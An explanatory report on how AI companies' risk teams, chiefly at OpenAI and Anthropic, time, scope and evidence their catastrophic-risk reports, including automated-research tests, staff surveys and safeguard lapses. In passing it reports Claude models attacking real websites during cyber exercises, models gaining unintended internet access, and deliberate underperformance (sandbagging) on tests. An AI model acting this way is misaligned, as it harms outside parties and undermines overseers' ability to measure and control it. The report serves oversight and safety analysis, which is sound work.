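# How AI companies' risk teams report on catastrophic risk and advise on plans

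## What a periodic risk report is and who reads it

Some AI companies have a team, here called the risk team, that assesses whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. The team tests the models, tracks how people misuse them and forecasts what the next models will be able to do. A periodic risk report is such a company's scheduled assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models taken together.

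OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) gives an early description of the job. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team to run evaluations (tests of what a model can do), monitor misuse, look for kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet, and forecast changes in the level of risk. Every month the team was to report on this work to the company's leadership, the board of directors, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews risk findings and makes recommendations to leadership. The report was to summarise the latest evidence and recommend the changes OpenAI needed to make to plan ahead.

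To develop its recommendations, the team had to consult the security, policy research and other teams and collect the protective measures they proposed. It could also argue for changing the framework, but it then had to supply new wording and evidence for and against the change.

OpenAI gave a hypothetical example of planning ahead. The team discovers a much better way of prompting a model, updates its projections, and concludes that the risk from cyberattacks will reach "critical", the top of a four-step scale, within six months, once a new model finishes training. It puts the forecast in its report and asks for urgent handling. The SAG and the CEO agree, and OpenAI stops developing that model until it has measures that bring the risk down to "high" or below. The report arrives before anything has gone wrong. Much of its value is the six months' notice, since measures such as tighter security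 take a long time to put in place.

OpenAI meant the monthly report for its board and employees. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published company-wide reports, which it calls Risk Reports, since February 2026, and now commits to one every three to six months. Unlike OpenAI with its monthly report, Anthropic also has to explain to outsiders whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. A Risk Report therefore has to combine two different kinds of writing, advice to someone who has yet to decide and a public defence of a decision.

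### What counts as catastrophic

In 2023, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. This included existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for such risks, uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, sets no numerical threshold for these harms.

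A cyberattack that cost the world economy $300 billion and killed nobody would meet OpenAI's definition on financial damage alone. Under Anthropic's wording, people could argue at length about whether it had destabilised global systems. OpenAI's wording was also vague, because it used the word "many". In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI defined "severe harm" more exactly, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These numbers make it easier to hold the company to its definition. Because their definitions differ, two companies could both report a low risk of catastrophe and have different events in mind.

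### The basic terms, applied to a biological weapon

A threat model is a specific account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. "AI might help with bioweapons" is too vague to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 divides that concern into two threat models. In the first, individuals or small groups with limited resources use an AI model to gain access to a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. In the second, a better-resourced team, perhaps with expert backing, uses one to create a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The two need separate tests, because testing whether a model can guide a biology undergraduate through known steps reveals little about whether it can stand in for a world-class specialist.

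A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards or further analysis. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. OpenAI's 2023 scale had several thresholds. A model rated "medium" gave meaningful help to experts. A model rated "high" could give meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat. One way for a model to reach "critical" was to enable anyone to create a known threat.

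It is not always clear whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its policy, it wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk. Anthropic's main safeguard against biological misuse is a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also vets the users it exempts from blocking, pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, because a thief could use them to run the model without the classifiers.

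Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for a company's safeguards. OpenAI planned to score each category of risk before and after safeguards, and to release a model only if the second score was "medium" or lower. A model can have an alarming ability and still pose a low residual risk. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, but the company rated the remaining risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible".

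Such a rating is reliable only if the safeguards it assumes are in place. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic later found that for eleven months its blocking classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. In August it revised its February risk rating from very low to low. It did so because it had overlooked a missing safeguard, not because the February models had become better at biology.

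Marginal risk is the risk a company adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker filters, another such model may add little risk, even if the overall risk is high. Anthropic's policy commits it to acknowledging significant risk "in absolute terms" even when its own marginal contribution is small. In the February report, "absolute" described the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, but in version 3.4 of the policy it refers to the risk left over after Anthropic's own safeguards.

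### Other safety documents

Outsiders most often confuse risk reports with system cards, which a company publishes with a single model's release to describe the model's tests and safeguards. Risk reports draw heavily on system cards, but they also cover the company's security and other safeguards more fully, include models that the company only uses internally, and end with an overall judgement of risk.

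Internal models are perhaps the strongest reason for having both system cards and risk reports. Companies publish a system card when they release a model, so a powerful model that stays inside the company may never get one. In August, Anthropic used its Risk Report to disclose an internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as saying it had no current plans to release the model. Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability.

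Companies also write reports on a single aspect of a model. Anthropic introduced Capability Reports and Safeguard Reports in 2024. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports describe how the company designs its safeguards and checks that they work. The SAG reviews them with a companion report, judges the residual risk and, according to OpenAI, advises leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Other reports cover a single danger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for instance, analyses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview would act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's policy also requires an off-cycle update, a risk analysis published between scheduled reports, when a new model changes the risk assessment enough.

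An incident report starts from a specific event. After Claude models took offensive actions on the real internet during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic published an analysis of one model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic altered the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress pressed the company for a complete timeline, the results of its experiments and the full findings of an independent review. Companies also publish similar reports on misuse they have caught. In September, Anthropic (2026) described cases it had disrupted since December 2025, including biological misuse. Whoever writes a risk report uses such events as evidence and has to judge what they imply about failures that nobody has found yet.

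A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is harder to separate from a risk report. Anthropic's previous policy required something similar, an "affirmative case", for any model that crossed a high threshold of skill in AI research. The company would have had to identify the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that this was becoming harder to establish. It published a report on possible sabotage by the model anyway.

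If a safety case is unconvincing, the developer has no grounds for using the system as proposed, but a risk report that ends in a rating of "high" is still complete and may be the most useful one the team ever writes. Anthropic's policy even allows the company to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high, on the grounds that its own marginal contribution is small, though it must then argue this openly and get additional approval. Parts of a risk report can still work as a safety case. For example, the sabotage section of the February report rests on four numbered claims about Claude's behaviour and abilities.

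### Who reads it, and for what

Executives use the report to make decisions. At OpenAI in 2023, the CEO or a delegate made them. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide whether plans for development and release can stand. They can't tell from a rating alone, such as "low risk, biological weapons", whether to delay a launch, vet exempted users more strictly or change nothing. They need options, with the drawbacks of each and the time it takes. OpenAI asked its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for measures as targeted and undisruptive as safety allowed, with a pause in development or deployment as the last resort.

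Directors must oversee those executives but depend on them for most of their information. OpenAI promised to give its board the relevant documents without being asked. Anthropic sends the report, the decision and the internal feedback to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a governance body separate from the board. The feedback may be the most valuable of these, because a director who sees only the final report cannot easily tell which conclusions the company's own experts disputed.

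Staff carry out the work, so they need to know which safeguards the company has promised, on which systems, and by when. They are also well placed to notice errors in the report. For example, the engineers who run a contractor platform are more likely than any executive to know whether its filters are on. These are practical reasons to share the report widely inside the company. Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with the rest of its regular-clearance staff.

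An external reviewer, an outside organisation that gives its own judgement of the report, needs to see enough of the evidence and reasoning to be able to disagree, including some that the company withholds from the public. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, received non-public material when it examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not have to show that the risk was high to reach that conclusion. Most other readers still rely mainly on the company's own account. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by governance researchers at GovAI, values Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

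To enforce rules, governments need fixed definitions and statements that an official can find to be true or false. A coverage date, the date up to which a company says its report is complete, is much more helpful for this than a plain-language notion of catastrophe. Both companies address legal requirements in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* for models under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI notes there that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

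In each reporting cycle, the risk team uses evidence about the models and their safeguards to state a level of risk for each threat model. The team then recommends changes, and leadership decides which to make. Outside reviewers test the reasoning, and the company publishes what it can and gives governments what the law requires. The company corrects the report's errors in the next one.

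## When reports are written and which models they cover

A risk report helps with a decision only if it arrives beforehand, and it covers only the models the company includes. OpenAI and Anthropic have timed their reports in three ways: on a fixed schedule, with each new model, and in response to an event.

### Calendars, releases and events

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the Preparedness team was to report every month, though the chair of the SAG, the company's leadership or the board could change the interval. OpenAI planned to run evaluations on a separate schedule, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

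Test results were to feed into the monthly report. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical scenarios, a newly trained model's persuasion rating rises to "high" in the report, and OpenAI then holds back the release until safeguards lower the risk to "medium".

It is unclear whether the team ever wrote these reports, which would have been internal. The best public clue is *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of a new version. OpenAI wrote that it had focused on producing Capabilities Reports, its new name for the Preparedness Scorecard, the table of risk ratings that the team had to keep up to date. It listed six releases for which it had published findings, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and did not mention a monthly report. This is consistent with a team that worked release by release, but also with one that sent the board a monthly report without telling the public.

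OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties reports to deployments. Before OpenAI deploys a covered model, staff compile its automated test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.

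OpenAI applies this process to every frontier model it plans to release. Some changes to an existing model can also require a new analysis, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) or releasing its weights, because these changes could make the old analysis wrong. The process also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. But OpenAI's promise to publish results covers only "major deployments", so it may never publish a report on an internal agent.

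A report tied to a release reaches OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) when the group has a decision to make. But such reports can miss risks that have nothing to do with a release. Criminals may find a new use for a model that came out a year ago, or several models may together create a risk that none of them creates alone. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, its risk team had a chance every month to report such risks. In 2025, OpenAI promised to review its safeguards if it found reasonable evidence that they were not working as expected, but set no deadline.

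This approach still seems to be in use. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, it was still using the Preparedness Framework to assess a new model.

Some findings can't wait for a release or the end of the month. In 2023, OpenAI let the Preparedness team request a fast track when a severe risk developed quickly. The SAG would process the team's report urgently, and its chair would arrange an immediate response with leadership. OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year so that staff could practise for emergencies.

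In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model it was testing. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. A notice written overnight can hardly contain the analysis of a full risk report, but it gives people who defend computer networks a chance to prepare before the launch.

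Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and a new model can trigger an off-cycle update. The company had set a similar trigger when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It kept that promise in February 2026 with its report on Opus 4.6.

In early 2026, GovAI counted 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but it knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. California's SB 53 sets another schedule, with quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

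| Report | What starts it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monthly report (2023) | The calendar, with an adjustable interval | Test results, misuse, new kinds of risk and forecasts |
| OpenAI: fast track (2023) | A severe risk that develops quickly | That risk |
| OpenAI: Capabilities and Safeguards Reports (2025) | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | That deployment, including some internal agents |
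| Anthropic: Risk Report (version 3.4) | The calendar, every three to six months | All public models and some internal ones |
| Anthropic: off-cycle update (version 3.4) | A much more capable public model or a much riskier internal one | That model |

### The coverage date

A long report takes weeks to write, and the company keeps changing in the meantime. Anthropic therefore sets a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. The report may mention later developments, but Anthropic does not guarantee that it includes them all.

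Anthropic introduced the rule in version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. It wanted its Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, and expected this to be easier if authors did not have to cover very recent changes at short notice. The August report used the full allowance straight away. It covers the period to 15 July and, as The Next Web noted, came out 30 days later, on 14 August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) remarked that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

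Anthropic's first attempt was slower. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released a trial report on misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, as practice for later obligations. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied mostly on evidence available by 20 August, when Anthropic sent the main draft to an internal review team and to METR. The report was about ten weeks out of date at publication, but it came with two reviews. The 30-day limit leaves little time for review before a report is published. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review under version 3.4, it asks for comments within 30 days of reviewers receiving the report, so the comments may well come after publication.

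### Which internal models count

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model publicly available on the coverage date, but only some internal models. An internal model is covered if it is in use on that date and Anthropic has determined by publication that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in a previous Risk Report. For this comparison, Anthropic considers only risks from high-stakes misalignment and from automated research. Any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

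The test does not cover chemical and biological weapons, so an internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens would not have to appear in a report for that reason alone. This is presumably because few people can use an internal model and Anthropic knows who they are. That is less reassuring after contractors used Claude models without the blocking classifiers for eleven months, which showed that a company's own systems can be open to many people.

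Anthropic has also changed what it compares internal models with. In version 3.0, as GovAI quoted it, the company looked for risks "above and beyond those posed by" its public models. In version 3.4, the baseline is any model in an earlier Risk Report, public or not, so it now includes Model 2, the unreleased model in the August report. Read literally, the rule would let Anthropic leave Model 2 out of the next report, along with any unreleased successor that was not significantly riskier. Anthropic can still add models voluntarily, and it would be odd for it to leave out its most capable one.

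Whether one model is "significantly" more capable than another can depend on the measure. According to thezvi, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, however, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The difference might seem minor on the index alone, but the second test bears more directly on automated research. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, so it will have to make this judgement often.

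### How long a new fact can wait

Suppose a Risk Report has a coverage date of 1 January and is published on 31 January. If Anthropic learns something important on 2 January, the report may omit it, and the next report isn't due until the end of July. The information could therefore be missing from Risk Reports for about seven months, which is the one-month gap between the coverage date and publication plus the six-month maximum between reports.

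If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, over a seven-month wait. If the best models at the start could do tasks that take a person ten hours, the best models at the end could do tasks that take about 34 hours. Risk may not grow at the same rate as task length, so this is only a rough guide to how dated a report can become.

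Most of the delay comes from the interval between reports. If Anthropic abolished the 30-day allowance and kept the six-month interval, task length would still grow 2.8-fold during the longest wait. If it kept the allowance and published every three months, the longest wait would fall to four months, and task length would double in that time. With monthly reports and no gap before publication, it would grow by a factor of about 1.2. When reports come every six months with a one-month gap, the longest wait is seven months, but the average wait for a fact that turns up at a random time is four months.

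These delays mainly affect outsiders. Anthropic's executives can learn about a problem the day someone finds it, and the company has committed to brief the LTBT regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. Outside researchers and customers have no such channel.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in this gap, on 24 July (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The August report's coverage had ended nine days earlier, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also notes. The report came out three weeks after the launch, when Opus 5 was the newest Claude model. If Anthropic takes the full six months again, the first Risk Report that has to cover Opus 5 will appear in mid-February 2027, almost seven months after the launch.

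### What off-cycle updates repair

Anthropic's off-cycle updates have two triggers. The first is when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every publicly analysed model. It then has 30 days to publish. In both cases an analysis in a system card counts as public, so Anthropic does not need to have covered the earlier models in a Risk Report.

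Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's alignment risks is dated 7 April 2026, more than four months before the August report. The jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was large, equal to several release cycles by thezvi's estimate. Without the April analysis, Anthropic's latest such assessment through the spring and early summer would have been the February report, which covered much weaker models.

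Opus 5 did not meet the first trigger. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, and found no new concerning alignment properties. If that is right, readers lose little by waiting a long time for a Risk Report, because they can read the analysis of Fable 5. But the judgement is Anthropic's own, and a model can match its predecessor overall while being better at one dangerous task.

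The system card was also soon out of date. On 24 July, Anthropic reassured readers about Opus 5 partly by citing its earlier assessment that Fable 5's alignment risk was very low. Three weeks later, in the August report, it raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. Axios attributed the change to a set of recent cybersecurity incidents. Someone who read only the system cards could have missed the change, which is a good reason to keep a scheduled report even when every release has its own document.

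The second trigger is weak because its 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that a model is riskier, and the company has set no deadline for making that determination. A model could be in internal use for months while staff argued about its test results. They might also fail to notice a problem. thezvi points out that models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases, and that Anthropic found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

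A larger gap is that both triggers depend on a new model, so neither applies if a safeguard fails on an old one. Anthropic's policy is generally to report changes and deviations in its safeguards in later Risk Reports. For example, classifiers were missing on the contractor platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic described the lapse in the August report. Neither trigger would have required earlier disclosure, and for months the public had a February rating that assumed the safeguard was in place.

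### The case for taking longer

Companies could remedy this by publishing reports more often. Anthropic tried a shorter interval for its evaluations, before Risk Reports existed, and gave it up.

Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat its evaluations every three months. In 2024 it finished a round three days late. It disclosed this that October, when it revised the policy and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the three extra days had improved the results by giving staff time to refine their elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, because a determined attacker may get more out of it than the testers did. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best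 answer.

A three-day overrun is a weak reason to double a deadline, and a company that has just missed one has an interest in a looser rule. Anthropic's stronger argument is its finding that the three-month schedule pushed teams to keep running evaluations when they should have been testing more comprehensively and improving their methods. This is plausible for any small group of specialists, because people who have to run the existing tests every quarter are likely to have too little time to design better ones. The problem matters more when the old tests have stopped being informative.

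Speed can also lead to mistakes. Three days after publishing its analysis of Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The original could have left readers too confident in the monitoring. Nothing shows that haste caused the mistake, but tighter deadlines would leave less time to catch similar ones. Few people would closely read a monthly report as long as Anthropic's have been. The February report ran past 100 pages, and thezvi put the August one at 186.

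In 2024, Anthropic required a new assessment after six months, or sooner if a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. The triggers in version 3.4 have no compute threshold and depend on what the company considers "significant". A numerical threshold is cruder, since a model can become more dangerous without much extra computing power, but with one, a company can't easily convince itself that no assessment is needed.

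Putting short notices and full reports on different schedules would make it easier to reconcile the delays with the 2024 experience. OpenAI already splits its testing this way. It runs automated evaluations on every covered model, and experts do slower "deep dives" to check that those evaluations still measure the right things. Anthropic could similarly add a third reporting trigger for a serious failure of a safeguard. If it had published a page or two within 30 days of the discovery, readers would have known in the spring or early summer that the February rating was in doubt, and the full analysis could still have waited until August.

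## What evidence the risk team collects

A full risk report needs several kinds of evidence because each kind can mislead in its own way, whereas a short notice can rely on a single test result. For example, Anthropic had to replace much of its evidence on the risk from automated AI research between February and August 2026.

AI models could take over most of the work of building better AI models. In February, Anthropic wrote that the resulting speed-up could abruptly shift power within and between countries, and that models with dangerous goals could do unbounded harm if they carried out much of the research. Its policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In a passage that thezvi quotes from the August report, Anthropic treats this doubling as only a possible early warning. It considers a far more extreme scenario most relevant to its decisions, in which automated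 research produces as much progress within a year as a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective compute would.

Nobody can test for that directly, so the risk team has to infer how close it is from smaller tasks, the experience of staff and the rate at which new models improve.

### Capability tests

In a capability test, the risk team gives a model a task and grades the result. The team can run the same test on every new model and compare the scores. The February report used three of these tests for automated research. On the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 problems. On an internal suite in which a model improves machine-learning code and trains smaller models, it got full or nearly full marks on most tasks. It scored 0.613 on a second internal suite, which included scaled-down versions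 of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on.

That last score was 0.013 above the "rule-out" mark of 0.6 that Anthropic had set for the suite. A score below the mark lets Anthropic rule out that a model matches an entry-level researcher, but a score above it doesn't settle the question. The mark came from the judgement of the suite's designer, so such a small margin means little. By February, then, Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the limit of what one of the three tests could measure, and another could no longer support a claim of low ability.

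Researchers call a test saturated when models score so highly that it can't detect further improvement. A saturated test doesn't show that a model can do the whole job being tested, because tests tend to use tasks with a clear right answer. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 might be approaching the level of entry-level researchers on such well-scoped tasks, but that it was still far from being able to automate all of the company's AI research. It conceded the same month that such judgements were "more subjective than we would like".

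Scores can also be too low because testers fail to draw out what a model can do, a problem called weak elicitation. The gaps Anthropic admitted in its 2024 tests were of this kind.

Leaving out repeated attempts, for example, can make a large difference. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A tester who allows only one attempt will record a 20% success rate, which understates how well an attacker could do by retrying, if they can recognise a correct answer. Anthropic said it had disclosed the gaps in an internal report, believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and now tracked such gaps systematically. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and better prompting may not fix that.

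Simple grading mistakes are another source of error. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5. The card described a change to the grading of one test, but Anthropic had produced the published scores before making that change.

### The February staff survey

With fewer useful tests left, Anthropic had to base more of its argument on the opinions of staff. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether there was a better than 50% chance that, within three months, improvements to tools and scaffolding could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Scaffolding is the software around a model that helps it use tools and work through long tasks.

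Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought so. They said that the model could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation it would need to set priorities. They said it had "raw power" but lacked taste and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

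Staff notice things that tests miss, such as whether a model can pick a worthwhile problem. Anthropic asked about three months of further tooling, which made some allowance for weak elicitation. It also deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles, whereas its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users.

METR still concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. Answers are calibrated if the things people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

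The sample was small. If 17% of the technical staff had believed that the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The coarseness of the question seems a more serious fault, and surveying 160 people would not have fixed it. Someone who put the chance of replacement at 5% and someone who put it at 45% would both have answered no. If all 16 people had put it at 45%, that would have been alarming, but Anthropic would have reported the same result.

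The question is also hard to answer, because respondents have to judge the present model, imagine three months of engineering work and decide how good an entry-level researcher is. The productivity estimates suggest how much such guesses can vary. One participant thought the model made people 1.3 times as productive, and another thought eight times. Some of this variation is probably real, because people do different jobs, but it is hard to base a risk rating on estimates that differ so much.

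Counting a missing answer as a no barely changes the statistics, even if the missing answer was to the main question. The error made the result look slightly more reassuring than it was, but it matters more as a sign of how carefully Anthropic handled evidence it was relying on.

METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer response options. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Asking about replacing a whole employee will not reveal this acceleration, since a model could double everyone's speed and still be unable to do any one person's job.

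### CoBench and the August report

By August, the task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic was also seeing early signs of acceleration, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), and Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. Staff opinion seems to have shifted too. According to thezvi's account of the August report, a substantial number of engineers now thought the model might be able to replace junior employees within several months.

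Anthropic therefore introduced CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the tasks that Claude Mythos Preview could already do reliably, which keeps the test hard enough to separate newer models. The scores below come from thezvi. The figures for general capability come from a social media user quoted in *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

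| Model | General capability index | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |

CoBench is closer to Anthropic's real work than a public set of coding problems, and nobody outside the company could have trained a model on its answers. But Mythos 5 scores higher than Mythos Preview on the general index and 4.5 points lower on CoBench. This is especially odd because the filter removed the tasks Mythos Preview was best at, which should have lowered its score most. Mythos 5 may be worse at diagnosing problems, or differences of a few points may be mostly noise. Either way, Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is weaker evidence of a jump than its 8-point lead over Mythos Preview.

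The filter also makes it easy to misread the percentages. Suppose Mythos Preview could reliably do half of the original problems, and Model 2 could do all of those too. Model 2's score of 62.8% on the remaining problems would then equal about 81% on the full set. Readers need to know how many problems Anthropic removed before they can tell what share of this work the model can do.

Accounts of the August report also disagree about the 85% mark that Anthropic compares these scores with. According to thezvi, it is the level at which Anthropic thinks a model could fully substitute for its research staff. 新智元 describes it as the success rate of Anthropic's own researchers on the same test. Both could be true if Anthropic based the mark on how well its researchers did. But a substitution level would still be a judgement, like the 0.6 mark in February, rather than a measured result.

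Even a score of 85% would not show whether the model could do the rest of a researcher's job, because CoBench includes only problems that somebody had already noticed, considered worth solving and solved. In February, staff had criticised Opus 4.6 mainly for being weak at the steps that come before solving a problem, such as setting priorities.

### Measures of research speed

If tests can't show how much AI helps, the team can look at whether research is speeding up. For the February report, Anthropic plotted its models' improvement over time, measured by how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. It estimated, with low confidence, that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

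In August, Anthropic used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. According to thezvi, the Opus models matched the trend Anthropic had extrapolated from earlier models, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic did not believe that AI assistance had caused the jump. It judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed.

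To make such a judgement, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which no chart can show. thezvi found the straight line hard to reconcile with the acceleration he saw elsewhere, and wondered whether progress was also getting harder to make. If so, AI could be doing far more of the work while the line stayed straight. The measure also lags, because a speed-up in research this month may show up only in a model that Anthropic finishes much later.

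Progress can speed up less than staff do. Suppose a ten-week project consists of five weeks of work by people and five weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI doubles the speed of the people, the project takes seven and a half weeks, which is 1.33 times as fast. In April, Anthropic clarified that its threshold referred to a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not in the productivity of researchers. The company said that this did not significantly change its policy. But the median participant in the February survey had already reported a doubling of productivity, so if the threshold had referred to productivity, Anthropic could have reached it before its first Risk Report.

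In September, Anthropic added a measure of Claude's role in its AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how the company used Slack messages and other internal records to place this research on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

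The records show what people did, which is an advantage over asking them how they feel about a model. However, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a more basic problem, which is that having AI changes what work a company does. If Claude produces thousands of charts that nobody would have bothered to make by hand, its share of the work goes up, but research may not speed up.

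This evidence leaves so much room for interpretation that careful people can read it differently. In September, Anthropic judged that the newly released Claude Fable 5.1 was speeding up the company's research in line with current trends. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive non-public data and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

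### Expert interviews and forecasts

Anthropic is also concerned about automated research in other fields, where it has fewer records of its own. For the August report it interviewed specialists. One estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. In biotechnology, interviewees thought language models were not yet affecting development times much, because physical work takes so long and companies had not reorganised around the technology. Anthropic also looked at energy, semiconductors, weapons development, neurotechnology and nanotechnology, and mostly found it too early to see an effect.

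Interviewing specialists is a quick way to learn where the bottlenecks are. A specialist can explain, for example, why a model that is good at designing experiments may not shorten a project. Interviews are a poor way to get numbers, though. The 10% for robotics is one person's estimate, and someone else in the field might have said zero or 50%. Specialists may also have little idea of what the next model will do. thezvi suspected that those in biotechnology were underestimating future progress.

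In principle, forecasts address that last problem. The team can extend a trend line or ask people for probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 plan for early warnings depended on forecasts. Anthropic's first policy similarly included a safety buffer meant to leave room for models to grow sixfold in scale. In 2024, the company admitted that in one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give such predictions confidently. It had relied on observation and rough predictions.

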